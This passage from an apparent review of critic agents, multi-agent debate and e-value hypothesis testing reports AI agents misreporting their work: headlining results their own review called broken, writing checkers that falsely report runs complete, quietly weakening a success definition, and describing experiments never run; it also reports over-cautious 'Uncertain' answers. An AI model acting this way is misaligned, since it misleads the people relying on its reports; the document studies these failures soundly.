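Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to conformity, but their third condition suggests that reading a lot of confident reasoning on any subject may be enough to make a small model's confidence less informative. In that condition, agents read other agents' reasoning about *unrelated* problems before revising. That text gave them nothing relevant to conform to, yet their confidence gap still fell below the solo gap in all six comparisons.

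In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better in the second round than in the first (AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.61), but it was still a poor guide to correctness. Answers with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 63% for answers with 60% to 70% confidence. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence and only 0.10 with correctness.

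In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of AI judges that read a debate without taking part became 3.3 to 4.7 points less confident. This fits the idea that arguing a side raises confidence, though the comparison between judges and debaters is across different studies. The judges' lower confidence wasn't much more informative about whether an answer was correct. Matching the belief the researchers had induced in a judge added 10 points to its confidence in an answer, while being correct added only 3.5.

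### Debate or a simple vote

Poorly calibrated debaters might be acceptable if debate produced better answers. Debate often beats a single agent, but it uses several agents, so it should also be compared with several agents voting without debate.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate. They had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, and compared a vote on the first answers with nine versions of debate. With Qwen, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single agent, 73.8% for the best version of debate, and 76.9% for the vote. With Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%.

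The size of the vote's lead depends on the tasks. With Qwen, the lead comes entirely from a plain arithmetic test, where the vote scored 99% and the version of debate that did best overall scored 76%. Without that test, both score 73%. With Llama, the vote still leads by about two points. It is therefore more accurate to say that debate adds little to a vote than that it does harm, and a vote takes much less compute.

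Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief is a tally of votes for each answer. Suppose an agent has three votes for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads five answers from agents just like itself and adds them to its tally. On average, three of the five will be right, and the new belief is

(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 60%

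Suppose an agent's belief is a tally of five votes, three of them for the right answer, and a round of debate adds five more. The right answer's share starts at 60%, then rises to 80% if all five new votes are right or falls to 30% if all five are wrong. Individual debates drift towards the truth or away from it, but the average stays the same, which makes the process what mathematicians call a *martingale*. In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy was nearly flat from round to round. The tally also doubles from five votes to ten without any new evidence about the question, which may be one way for agents to become more certain without becoming more accurate.

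A majority vote cancels random mistakes. If five agents are each right 60% of the time on a two-option question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time. Debate reduces this advantage by making the agents more alike. In three of the six comparisons by Bertalanič and Fortuna, the average agent was more accurate after debating than after working alone, but the team's vote was less accurate. On the maths problems, voting added nine points to the average Llama agent's score when the agents worked alone, but only two after a debate.

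The mathematical model has a large gap because its agents count answers without reading the arguments. An agent that recognised a valid refutation would change its mind more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so its belief would drift towards the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a rival proof that debate converges on the truth if a correct answer is present at the start. Which proof applies depends on whether agents can tell good arguments from bad ones, which has to be measured.

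### When debate helps

Wu, Li and Li (2025) report the largest gains in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* Teams, usually of three models, solved logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents first assigned a role to every character, then argued about one character at a time and revised their answers. The share of agents with a fully correct solution rose from 35% to 77% on four-character puzzles and from 23% to 45% on eight-character puzzles.

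These are before-and-after figures, with no comparison group that revised alone, so much of the gain may come from going through the puzzle one character at a time. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, Qwen solved 26% of the maths problems in a single attempt, while ten agents that revised alone and voted solved 61%.

Wu and colleagues also found that when most of a team was wrong, the weakest model abandoned the majority's answer in 3.6% of cases and the strongest in 34.4%. When the majority was right, every model ended up with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Reversals of a wrong majority were rare, but they contributed the most to a team's final accuracy. These results are discouraging for a lone critic among several agreeing agents, though the difference between models suggests that stronger ones are more likely to accept a correct objection.

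Letting agents see one another's confidence made no significant difference in these puzzles. It did help in Lin and Hooi (2025), *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, perhaps because they first corrected the confidence, using Platt scaling and other methods fitted on separate questions. When GPT-4o-mini debated a Llama model on a broad knowledge test, the pair scored 78.3% without stated confidence, worse than Llama's 82.0% on its own. With corrected confidence, they scored 83.3%. Some of this gain came from settling disagreements by taking the more confident agent's answer instead of choosing at random. But the individual debaters also improved. Llama's final accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks rose from 69% to 75%.

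Lin and Hooi also tested a debate format that forces one agent to oppose the other's answer. It did worse than ordinary debate in seven of eight comparisons, because the opposing agent gave up answers it would have got right and defended wrong ones. Nemeth's experiments couldn't show this problem with devil's advocacy, since her advocates had no correct answer to abandon.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, tried to improve debate by starting with more varied answers, drawing ten and keeping the five that differed most. They also used reinforcement learning to reward agents for stating a confidence that matched whether they were right, and for answering correctly after reading other agents' answers and confidence. As a counterpart to the martingale result, they proved that the expected belief in the right answer rises with each round if more confident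 answers are more often correct and agents give them more weight.

With both changes, debate beat a plain vote in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by about 2.5 points on average. The largest gains, six to seven points, came on hard science questions and formal logic. Part of the improvement comes from training the agents to combine answers. The gain is only one to two points over agents that had this training but no reward for accurate confidence.

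Choosing varied answers raised the chance that at least one Qwen agent started with the right answer from 79% to 91%, but final accuracy rose by much less because the agents often didn't choose the right answer when they had it. Choi and colleagues found the same limit. When they used the known answers to freeze every agent that reached the right one, five-round debates among Qwen agents averaged 83%, compared with 77% for the vote. When they instead froze the agents that agreed with the majority, the average was only 75%.

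It may also help to debate only the doubtful cases. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), where agents classified how parts of an argument relate, debating every case improved 249 labels and worsened 236. Among the least certain cases, debate improved 54 labels and worsened 41. Among the most certain, 62% of its 49 changes were for the worse. Chance could explain the results in either of these smaller groups, but the pattern is plausible, and debating fewer cases saves money.

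### What agreement between critics is worth

Instead of having agents debate, a pipeline can run several critics separately and accept a conclusion if they all pass it. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the conclusion is correct if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Take the weaker critic from the earlier odds example, which passes 90% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125, so one pass raises a 30% chance of being true to 33%. If five critics are independent, meaning that one critic's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, five passes multiply the odds by 1.125 five times over:

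0.30 / 0.70 × 1.125⁵ = 0.77, or a probability of 44%

If the five are copies that always give the same verdict, the last four add nothing, and the probability stays at 33%.

Real critics are neither fully independent nor identical, and the benefit of using several shrinks quickly as their verdicts overlap. If the five critics give one shared verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, unanimous approval is worth only 36%.

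Mistaking identical copies for independent reviewers is a more serious error when the critics are better. Suppose each critic catches 80% of false claims instead of 20%. Five independent passes would then raise the probability that a claim is true from 30% to 99.9%, while five passes from identical copies would raise it only to 66%. A reader who made this mistake would be almost certain of conclusions that are false a third of the time.

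Better models also seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate models or had shared characteristics. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong. Using a critic from another company is a sensible precaution, but its independence needs checking.

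In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Voting cancels random mistakes a model makes on one attempt and not the next, which is why it did so well for Choi and colleagues, but it can't correct a misconception that most of the models share.

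*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the same problem in forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. With equally large errors and an average correlation of *r*, averaging *n* forecasts reduces random error as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones would. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are thus worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 about 2.1. The gap may be exaggerated. The human range comes from other research, and an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, however independently they work.

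*TRACE* (2026) concludes that an extra agent helps only as much as it reduces the correlation. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), adding agents improved accuracy, from 53.4% with two agents to 56.6% with six on a maths benchmark, while adding rounds of debate mostly did not. The conclusion in *TRACE* might explain this difference, since a new agent brings at least a fresh attempt, whereas another round lets the existing agents copy one another.

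### Agreement as corroboration in a working system

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* describes a system for driverless mining trucks that counts agreement among agents when it scores explanations of an incident. Up to five analyst agents examine the incident in separate sessions, each with its own approach, such as building a tree of possible faults or tracing the code. The system merges explanations that describe the same mechanism. A separate agent rates each merged explanation, and a fixed formula combines those ratings with the number of analysts that proposed it.

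Running the analysts in separate sessions prevents the copying that happens in a debate, and giving them different methods should add some variety. But they all run on Claude Sonnet 5 and start from the same timeline of events, which an earlier step extracts from the truck's recording. That step looks for anomalies, so it may leave out a fault that appears only as a missing message or a value within its normal range. The analysts can query the logs themselves, but if they all trust the timeline, they will all miss the fault and may agree on something else.

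The system identified the faulty file in its top three explanations in 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. The system cost about nine times as much per incident ($8.69 against $0.94). The two extra cases could be luck, and for the same money one could run the single agent nine times and take a vote.

The developers point out that eight of the nine best-ranked explanations accepted by a human expert came from two or more analysts. Applying the odds formula also requires the share of rejected explanations that came from two or more analysts. If that share were also eight in nine, agreement between analysts would provide no evidence.

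Results varied by case. In one, three analysts who hadn't seen the reporter's theory all identified a fault that appeared when the truck restarted, and the system correctly ranked that explanation first. In another, a truck failed to detect a ramp edge. Only one analyst traced the failure to the right part of the code, and the system ranked that explanation third. In a third case, the only analyst to find the cause was the one assigned to test the reporter's theory, and both experts gave that analyst's explanation the top score.

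The ranking may still help an engineer decide what to check first. By the more lenient expert's ratings, it put a correct explanation first in seven of nine solved cases, compared with about five expected from a random order. By the stricter expert's ratings, it did no better than random. Across all 36 explanations, however, the system's score had almost no correlation (0.02) with the experts' ratings of correctness. The developers therefore warn that the score ranks explanations within one incident and is not a probability of being correct.

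## Research pipelines that include a critic

*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, is the most direct test of whether a critic makes an AI pipeline's conclusions more accurate. Its pipelines propose, criticise and try to falsify scientific claims, and its main measure is the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false. It tested five leading models on verifying biomedical claims, interpreting synthetic statistical experiments and judging whether scientific ideas were new.

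The pipelines failed in opposite directions depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious and answered "Uncertain". In many conditions they accepted no claims, so the false discovery rate was undefined. GPT-5.4 labelled nearly all claims valid and had a false discovery rate of 0.75. The benchmark's abstract gives these results without the number of claims or the scores in each domain, so the results are better evidence of the direction of each model's error than of its size.

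The figure of 0.75 also depends heavily on the share of false claims in the test. A reviewer that accepts every claim has a false discovery rate equal to that share. If GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything, about three quarters of the claims it reviewed were false. On a set with only 10% false claims, the same behaviour would have produced a rate of about 0.10 and looked excellent.

A very low false discovery rate can also mislead. Suppose a pipeline reaches 100 conclusions, 30 of them true, and its critic accepts two true ones and answers "Uncertain" to the other 98. The false discovery rate is zero, but the critic has failed to accept 28 true conclusions. The rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of conclusions accepted.

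Abstaining is sometimes right, since the evidence may not settle a claim. Ding and colleagues note that an agent that abstains when its evidence is weak leaves fewer unsupported claims for a reviewer to catch. But they find that current agents lack this ability, and they cite work in which abstention often failed when a model was most uncertain. An agent that answers "Uncertain" to almost everything resembles Critic A, whose general doubts applied equally to true and false conclusions.

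A model's leniency isn't a fixed trait either, since GPT-5.4 accepted nearly everything here but rejected every proposal in *SoundnessBench* under the harsh prompt.

Repeated self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own output, raised the false discovery rate for every model in the benchmark. This fits the earlier studies that *Beyond Self-Critique* cites, in which language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Revision may also make a false claim more convincing by removing the loose wording that a reviewer would have questioned, without checking the claim itself.

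### What agents do with contrary evidence

A critic can improve a conclusion only if the pipeline responds to what the critic finds. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to evidence they gathered themselves. They ran agents more than 25,000 times across eight scientific domains. Some tasks were routine procedures, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating the sample and running flame tests, with too little liquid for redundant experiments.

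The team then sampled traces, the records of everything an agent did and wrote during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and marked which steps depended on which. People also labelled 25 traces and agreed with the model 96% of the time.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
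| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| The agent brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of traces in which agents ignored evidence at least once, not the share of evidence they ignored, and a long trace gives them many chances to do so. The rate was highest in the routine domains (82%), where agents performed best, and lowest in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%). In routine work, ignoring a result may often have been harmless.

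The 26% is a share of all traces, including those where the agent's first hypothesis was correct and it had nothing to revise, so it also doesn't measure how often agents change their minds when evidence refutes them. Agents updated a belief in only 29% of traces. If both patterns count updates in the same way, about nine in ten of those traces included an update that followed a refutation. Agents evidently can respond to a refutation, but these figures don't show how often they met one and carried on regardless.

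The rate of untested hypotheses is harder to excuse because it rose to 63% in the hypothesis-driven domains, where the purpose of the work is to test hypotheses. Language models often ran no test here, whereas in the Wason number task they ran tests but preferred confirming ones.

### What the scaffold can change

Ríos-García and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of which runs succeeded. The base model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the failures. If so, adding a critic probably wouldn't repair them either, because it usually means changing the scaffold to call a language model again with different instructions.

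However, the comparison covered only two scaffolds, and neither had a dedicated critic. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text. In the other, it makes the requests through a structured interface. The two differ mainly in how the model requests tools, so the small effect of switching between them is unsurprising.

The share of variance that a factor explains depends on how different the tested versions are. With two equally common scaffolds, the contribution grows with the square of the gap between them. If a scaffold with a critic opened a gap three times as large, and everything else stayed the same, the scaffold's share would rise from 1.5% to

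(1.5 × 9) / (1.5 × 9 + 98.5) = 12%

A gap ten times as large would raise the 1.5% to 60%. The 1.5% therefore describes two similar scaffolds and is not an upper limit on the effect a critic could have.

Another of their experiments gives better grounds for pessimism. Before a new attempt, the team gave the agent steps from an earlier successful run, including the reasoning, tool calls and results. In routine domains, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. When agents had to identify ions, work out a molecule's structure or plan a chemical synthesis, success improved only if they received nearly the whole run. A critic that points out a flaw gives much less help than a nearly complete run. However, giving an agent a correct opening step is different from raising an objection, and nobody in this experiment told an agent that its conclusion was wrong.

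In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the 1.5% figure to support the broader argument that a critic only selects among ideas the base model has already produced, so it can't make the model more likely to produce an unusual one. Two of the five authors also worked on the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, so this is not an independent reading of the results.

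The argument is sound for originality. A critic that reorders familiar hypotheses won't add the missing one, although its objections could prompt the proposer to look elsewhere. The argument is much weaker against a critic meant to reduce false conclusions, because it can do that by filtering the conclusions it is given. Critic B contributed no ideas of its own, but discarding the conclusions it doubted lowered the false discovery rate.

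### Correct objections that changed nothing

Ríos-García and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all from 2025 or earlier. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Eight agents each ran 100 tasks built from published research. Every run went from the initial idea to a written report and ended with the agent reviewing its own work.

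In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical problem during this review and then reported its conclusion without revising it. In 486 runs (60.8%), it left contradictory evidence unaddressed.

One agent tried to show that a small, interpretable model could forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems better than a neural network, and reported that the small model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had an R² of 0.076, where zero means no better than always predicting the average, and the agent noted that such networks typically score above 0.6. In its review section, the agent called the network "almost certainly broken" and the main finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added one line of code to compare the small model with a naive forecast, but it did neither and still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

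A critic that raised that objection would score well on any test of error detection. But someone who read only the abstract would still believe the comparison, even though the full report reveals that it is worthless. The review could even mislead hurried readers further, because they might notice the peer-review section and assume that the headline claim had held up under review.

Another agent had to recover physical parameters in six problems and was scored on its average improvement over a reference solution. One problem scored −12.1 and lowered the average to −2.03. Halving that shortfall would have raised the average by about one point. The agent correctly identified this problem in its log as the dominant one, but after one failed attempt to improve it, the agent switched to a problem where it already beat the reference. That raised the average only to −1.96.

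The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because an AI judge assigned the failure labels, using the code, logs and data. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, 85% of the judge's labels matched theirs. This is some evidence that the judge wasn't finding failures indiscriminately, even though it found about 16 different kinds per run. Fei and colleagues don't break this accuracy down by kind of failure. They are also less confident in the group of labels that includes the 82.5% finding, because those failures depend on a judgment about the agent's reasoning and leave less concrete evidence.

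Fei and colleagues attribute the failure to the models because it recurred in all eight agents. But each model ran in only one program (six in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI), so the comparison can't separate the model's effect from the program's. The set-up also didn't require the agent to act on its review. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether a different set-up would help, but they suggest that the software could reject a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This would probably have caught the heating case, but it wouldn't help when the agent never thinks of the alternative explanation.

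### Checks that inherit the mistake

Some self-checks fail earlier because they cannot detect the problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues (*Into the Unknown*, 2026) asked scientists for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nearly all the scientists had ties to US national laboratories. Nine agents each attempted 15 of these projects. When an agent stopped, the software relaunched it to assess its own work, for up to five rounds.

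None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The text did not match the code in 90 papers, the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 described work that the agent had not done. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found what they call lenient self-verification in 58. In those runs, the agents treated a limited check as proof that they had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

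In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that the experiments were complete, using the launch script as the list of expected runs. The program therefore reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Later reviews relied on the same program and also missed the four runs. A checker built from the original plan would have found them. AlphaLab has a similar weak point, since its builder and critic read the same file of domain knowledge.

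In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement and wrote up the shortfall instead of fixing it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, noted that its method had missed an efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on three other materials, then wrote the paper around these results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure because the agent stopped pursuing the goal. But for a reader who wants to know what is true, a paper that reports a missed target is far better than one that hides it.

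GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. All of them had the same opportunity to review their work, so these differences support the view of Ríos-García and colleagues that the base model matters most. One failed item was enough to fail a paper, but those six agents still had no passes when the threshold was relaxed to 90% of the items. The size of GPT-6 Astra's lead is less certain because that model was also the judge, and some models favour their own work.

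### Failures despite separate critics

In both benchmarks, the agents reviewed themselves. *Agon* describes a pipeline that follows most of the usual advice about critics. Each stage pairs a producing agent with a critic that starts from a fresh context and, where possible, runs on a different model. An internal auditor and then an external reviewer check the experiments. Over three months, the developers ran thousands of these cycles in more than ten fields.

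They still saw the agents treat weak results as breakthroughs, which they call the "eureka instinct". One agent presented a quick trial of five episodes as a finished result. Another reported that a robot controller was learning because its training error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although the controller had never completed the task. Agents also wrote that a hypothesis was confirmed when the results were statistically indistinguishable from noise. The opposite error occurred too. When a bug made a search program expand the worst option at every step, the agent explained the poor performance with a plausible theory instead of checking the values that would have exposed the bug.

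The developers think their critics can catch a failure only if some agent can see it and is assigned to look for it. In one case, a success rate rose from zero to 100% because an agent had quietly weakened the definition of success. The new number was consistent with the new definition, and no agent was assigned to check whether that definition was reasonable. Adding such an agent might fix this case, but the designer has to anticipate the failure first.

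Separate critics also caused harm. One reviewer, having read only the abstract of an existing paper, claimed that the paper conflicted with a proposed idea. It didn't, but the proposer changed the idea anyway, and several rounds of such changes turned it into a safe and uninteresting benchmark proposal. In a later stage, AI reviewers from several companies gave high scores to a draft whose opening sentences human readers found absurd. In response, the developers added auditors that look for passages that no longer read like human scientific writing, which the writer then has to fix. To prepare papers for hostile human reviewers, the pipeline also has a "killer reviewer", which builds the strongest case for rejecting the paper, and an adjudicator, which decides whether the paper already answers that case. The adjudicator is a sensible addition because it keeps the writer from giving in to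 every objection.

*Agon* gives no counts for any of these failures, which its developers observed in their own system. The observations show that separate critics don't prevent over-reading, but not how often it happens or how much worse it would be without critics.

### What happens when researchers remove the critic

Researchers can measure a critic's contribution by running the same pipeline without it, a test called an ablation. Several teams have run something close to an ablation, and their pipelines' results often got worse.

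*AutoScientists* (2026) has some of the best evidence in favour of criticism, because its outcome is a measured quantity. Its teams of agents run experiments and comment on one another's proposals and results. On a task to predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins in human blood plasma, the full system's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measurements. Without the comments, the correlation fell to 0.71, and the system dropped from the 80th percentile of the leaderboard to the 30th. But the comments also let agents share near-misses across teams, so the loss may come partly from missing information rather than missing criticism. On a task to speed up the training of a small language model, preventing the teams from reorganising themselves hurt performance more than removing the comments did.

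Comparing whole systems tells us less about a critic's effect than removing the critic from one system. *AutoResearchClaw* uses debate panels that include a contrarian, which looks for weaknesses in hypotheses, and a skeptic, which challenges the results. It outperformed AI Scientist v2, an earlier pipeline without such panels, by 54.7% on its developers' own benchmark, where a language model graded both systems against a rubric. But AI Scientist v2 also lacked automatic repair of failed experiments and a way to carry lessons from one run to the next, so the critical roles may account for little of the difference.

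*YouRA* (2026) offers a more direct test, although its scores come from a panel of four language models and not from a measured outcome. Its pipeline includes a reflection step that turns failures and partial successes into constraints on the next design. Removing this step significantly lowered scores across ten research tasks and three base models, which is encouraging because reflection is where contrary evidence affects what the pipeline does next. However, removing any of the other three components tested also lowered scores, and the developers found no reliable difference between the four effects. One of those components was a lasting record of hypotheses, evidence and failures, so keeping a record of objections may matter as much as raising them.

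*StatefulDiscovery* (2026) shows a trade-off that a single quality score would hide. An agent working without the framework made 381 claims, of which 47 (12.3%) counted as high quality. The evidence supported its claims better than those of any other version tested, but many of its claims were shallow. Adding a step to filter out unresolved or weakly supported claims raised the high-quality share but left fewer claims. A reader with little time to check claims may well prefer the shorter list, but someone looking for leads might not.

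Other results are less favourable. *HeurekaBench* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of a critic, by adding one to Biomni, a biomedical research agent that normally has none, either after the first plan or at the end of the analysis. A critic at the end could improve weak answers. It meaningfully improved 16 answers with GPT-OSS-120B as the base model, but only seven with Qwen3-235B, where it also made some of the stronger answers worse. A critic at the planning stage could disrupt the agent's reasoning. This conflicts with the argument that early criticism helps by stopping a mistake before later steps build on it. That argument assumes the critic is right, but a bad objection to a good plan also affects every later step.

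In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a panel of agents decides whether research ideas match in their methods. Without its critic, the panel had a precision of 0.897, so about 10% of the matches it accepted were false, and it found 32% of the true matches. With an extra analyst and an extra critic, about 8% of the matches it accepted were false, but it found only 20% of the true ones. The final system uses two analysts and an evaluator, with no critic. In the test, that panel accepted no false matches and found 30% of the true ones. Removing the analyst lowered precision to 0.78, so an agent that breaks an idea into its components may do more to prevent false matches than one that attacks the idea.

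Google's AI co-scientist is probably the best-known system of this kind, but there seems to be no published ablation of its critic. Google DeepMind (2026) calls its reflection agent a "virtual peer reviewer" that assesses each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty. A ranking agent then runs an "idea tournament" that compares hypotheses in pairs. A tournament produces a winner even if every hypothesis is false, so a high rank is a reason to test a hypothesis first but a poor basis for estimating how likely it is to be true.

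These ablations have the same confound as the devil's advocacy experiments, because removing a critic also removes an extra pass over the work. They measure predictive accuracy, quality scores and the precision of matches, so even the favourable results don't show whether a critic makes stated confidence more accurate.

### Making an objection binding

The heating case suggests that some pipelines would gain more from a rule about what happens after an objection than from a better critic. *ULTRADISCOVERY* (2026) describes both advisory and binding criticism. In the advisory form, a reviewer reads the agent's notes and lists up to five earlier beliefs that later evidence has contradicted. The agent may use, edit or ignore the list.

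In the binding form, each rival explanation comes with a concrete next step and the result that step should produce if the explanation is right. After the agent acts, a separate call to the model marks every explanation whose prediction failed. An explanation with two marks goes onto a list of ruled-out explanations, along with the reasons. Only a failed prediction counts as a mark, so vague complaints of the kind that shook the agents in Bui's experiments have no effect. The agent must also say in advance what would count against each explanation, which makes it harder to weaken the standard later in the way that happened in *Agon*.

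The danger is that a binding rule also enforces mistaken objections. Suppose a true explanation's prediction appears to fail in 10% of tests, because the data are noisy or the model misreads the result, and that these errors are independent. Over ten tests, the chance that the explanation gets at least two marks is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.26

The pipeline would therefore discard about a quarter of the true explanations it tested this often. With an error rate of 1%, it would discard only 0.4% of them. A designer needs to know how often the check behind a critic's objections is wrong before making those objections binding.

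## Checks with known error rates: statistical tests and formal proofs

Nobody knows how often most critic agents are wrong, and their error rate varies with the model, the prompt and the kind of claim. A designer can avoid part of this problem by asking the agent for a test instead of an opinion. The test must have a known limit on its false-pass rate, the share of false conclusions that pass.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, POPPER, for hypotheses that can be tested against data. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher whose logic of disproof ACH also borrows. POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis*, the claim that there is nothing to find, rather than the hypothesis itself. If the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein, the null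 hypothesis is that it doesn't. A hypothesis stays unvalidated unless POPPER collects enough evidence against its null, so the system doesn't need a critic to argue against the hypothesis.

### POPPER step by step

1. A design agent derives a measurable implication. It sees the hypothesis, the results of earlier tests and the names of the available tables and columns, but not the data. It might propose that if ZAP70 has nothing to do with interleukin-2, the two should not be active in the same tissues.
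2. The agent designs a falsification experiment, with its own null hypothesis, and revises the design to make it new, feasible and relevant.
3. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores how strongly the main null hypothesis implies the one in the experiment. POPPER discards designs with low scores.
4. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the experiment's null hypothesis is true.
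5. POPPER converts the p-value into an *e-value* and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.
6. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false-pass rate, POPPER stops and passes the hypothesis. Otherwise it designs another test, until it runs out of its budget of three to five tests.

### Why the bound holds

An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One can think of it as the return on a $1 bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair if the null is true. Multiplying e-values is like betting the whole return from one bet on the next. If the null is true, the gambler's average fortune never rises above $1, however many bets there are. The gambler can then reach $20 at most one time in 20, because reaching it more often would by itself push the average above $1. A threshold of 20 therefore limits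 the false-pass rate to 5%.

The gambler can choose each bet after seeing the earlier results, and can stop at any time, because no sequence of fair bets has an expected profit. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because someone who keeps testing until a p-value falls below .05 will eventually get one even if there is no effect.

POPPER's conversion is e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The paper's worked example fits κ = 0.5, which gives

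e = 0.5 / √p

If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of 0.5/√p is 1, as the definition requires.

Suppose α is .05, so the threshold is 20, and three tests give p-values of .01, .04 and .0625. The e-values are 5, 2.5 and 2. After two tests the product is 12.5, so POPPER continues. After the third it is

5 × 2.5 × 2 = 25

and the hypothesis passes. A p-value above .25 gives an e-value below 1, so an unsuccessful test lowers the total. This flexibility has a price, since a single test would need a p-value of .000625 or less to pass the hypothesis by itself.

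In the ZAP70 example, the first test gave a p-value of 1, which halved the evidence score from 1 to 0.5. The second (p = .0088) raised it to 2.67, the third failed to run, and the fourth gave p = .00047. The factors from the three completed tests multiply to about 61, but Huang and colleagues report 30.78, apparently because the software counted the failed run as a p-value of 1 and halved the score again. Either score exceeds the threshold of 10 for α = .10. Lowering the score for failed runs is a sensible precaution, because otherwise an agent could escape a bad result by letting the test crash.

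### Measured error rates

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER at α = .10 on 86 published findings from several fields and on two sets of hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune protein. They created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship. Each cell below gives the share of false hypotheses that passed, then the share of true ones that passed (the test's *power*).

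| Method | Published findings | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10%, 64% | 8%, 58% | 9%, 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13%, 61% | 34%, 90% | 30%, 72% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method instead of e-values | 31%, 74% | 26%, 80% | 17%, 65% |
| Coding agent that criticises and revises its own work | 12%, 48% | 10%, 18% | 7%, 7% |

Fisher's method is a standard way to combine p-values, but it assumes that the tests are independent and that their number doesn't depend on the results. The method in the last row is the closest to an ordinary critic. Its false-pass rates were about as low as POPPER's, but on the two gene tasks it also rejected most of the true hypotheses. On interferon-gamma it passed true and false hypotheses equally often, so its approval there was no evidence that a hypothesis was true.

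By the odds formula used earlier for reviewers, a pass from POPPER would raise a 30% chance that a hypothesis is true to about 74%. That is much better than most reviews of research proposals in *SoundnessBench*, but about one in four hypotheses that pass would still be false. The bound limits the share of false hypotheses that pass, not the false discovery rate, which is the share of passing hypotheses that are false. If a pipeline generates 1,000 hypotheses and only 50 are true, POPPER at its rates for published findings would pass about 32 true ones and 98 false ones. Huang and colleagues give the same warning and add that e-values work with known procedures for limiting the false discovery rate across many hypotheses, but they haven't tested POPPER that way.

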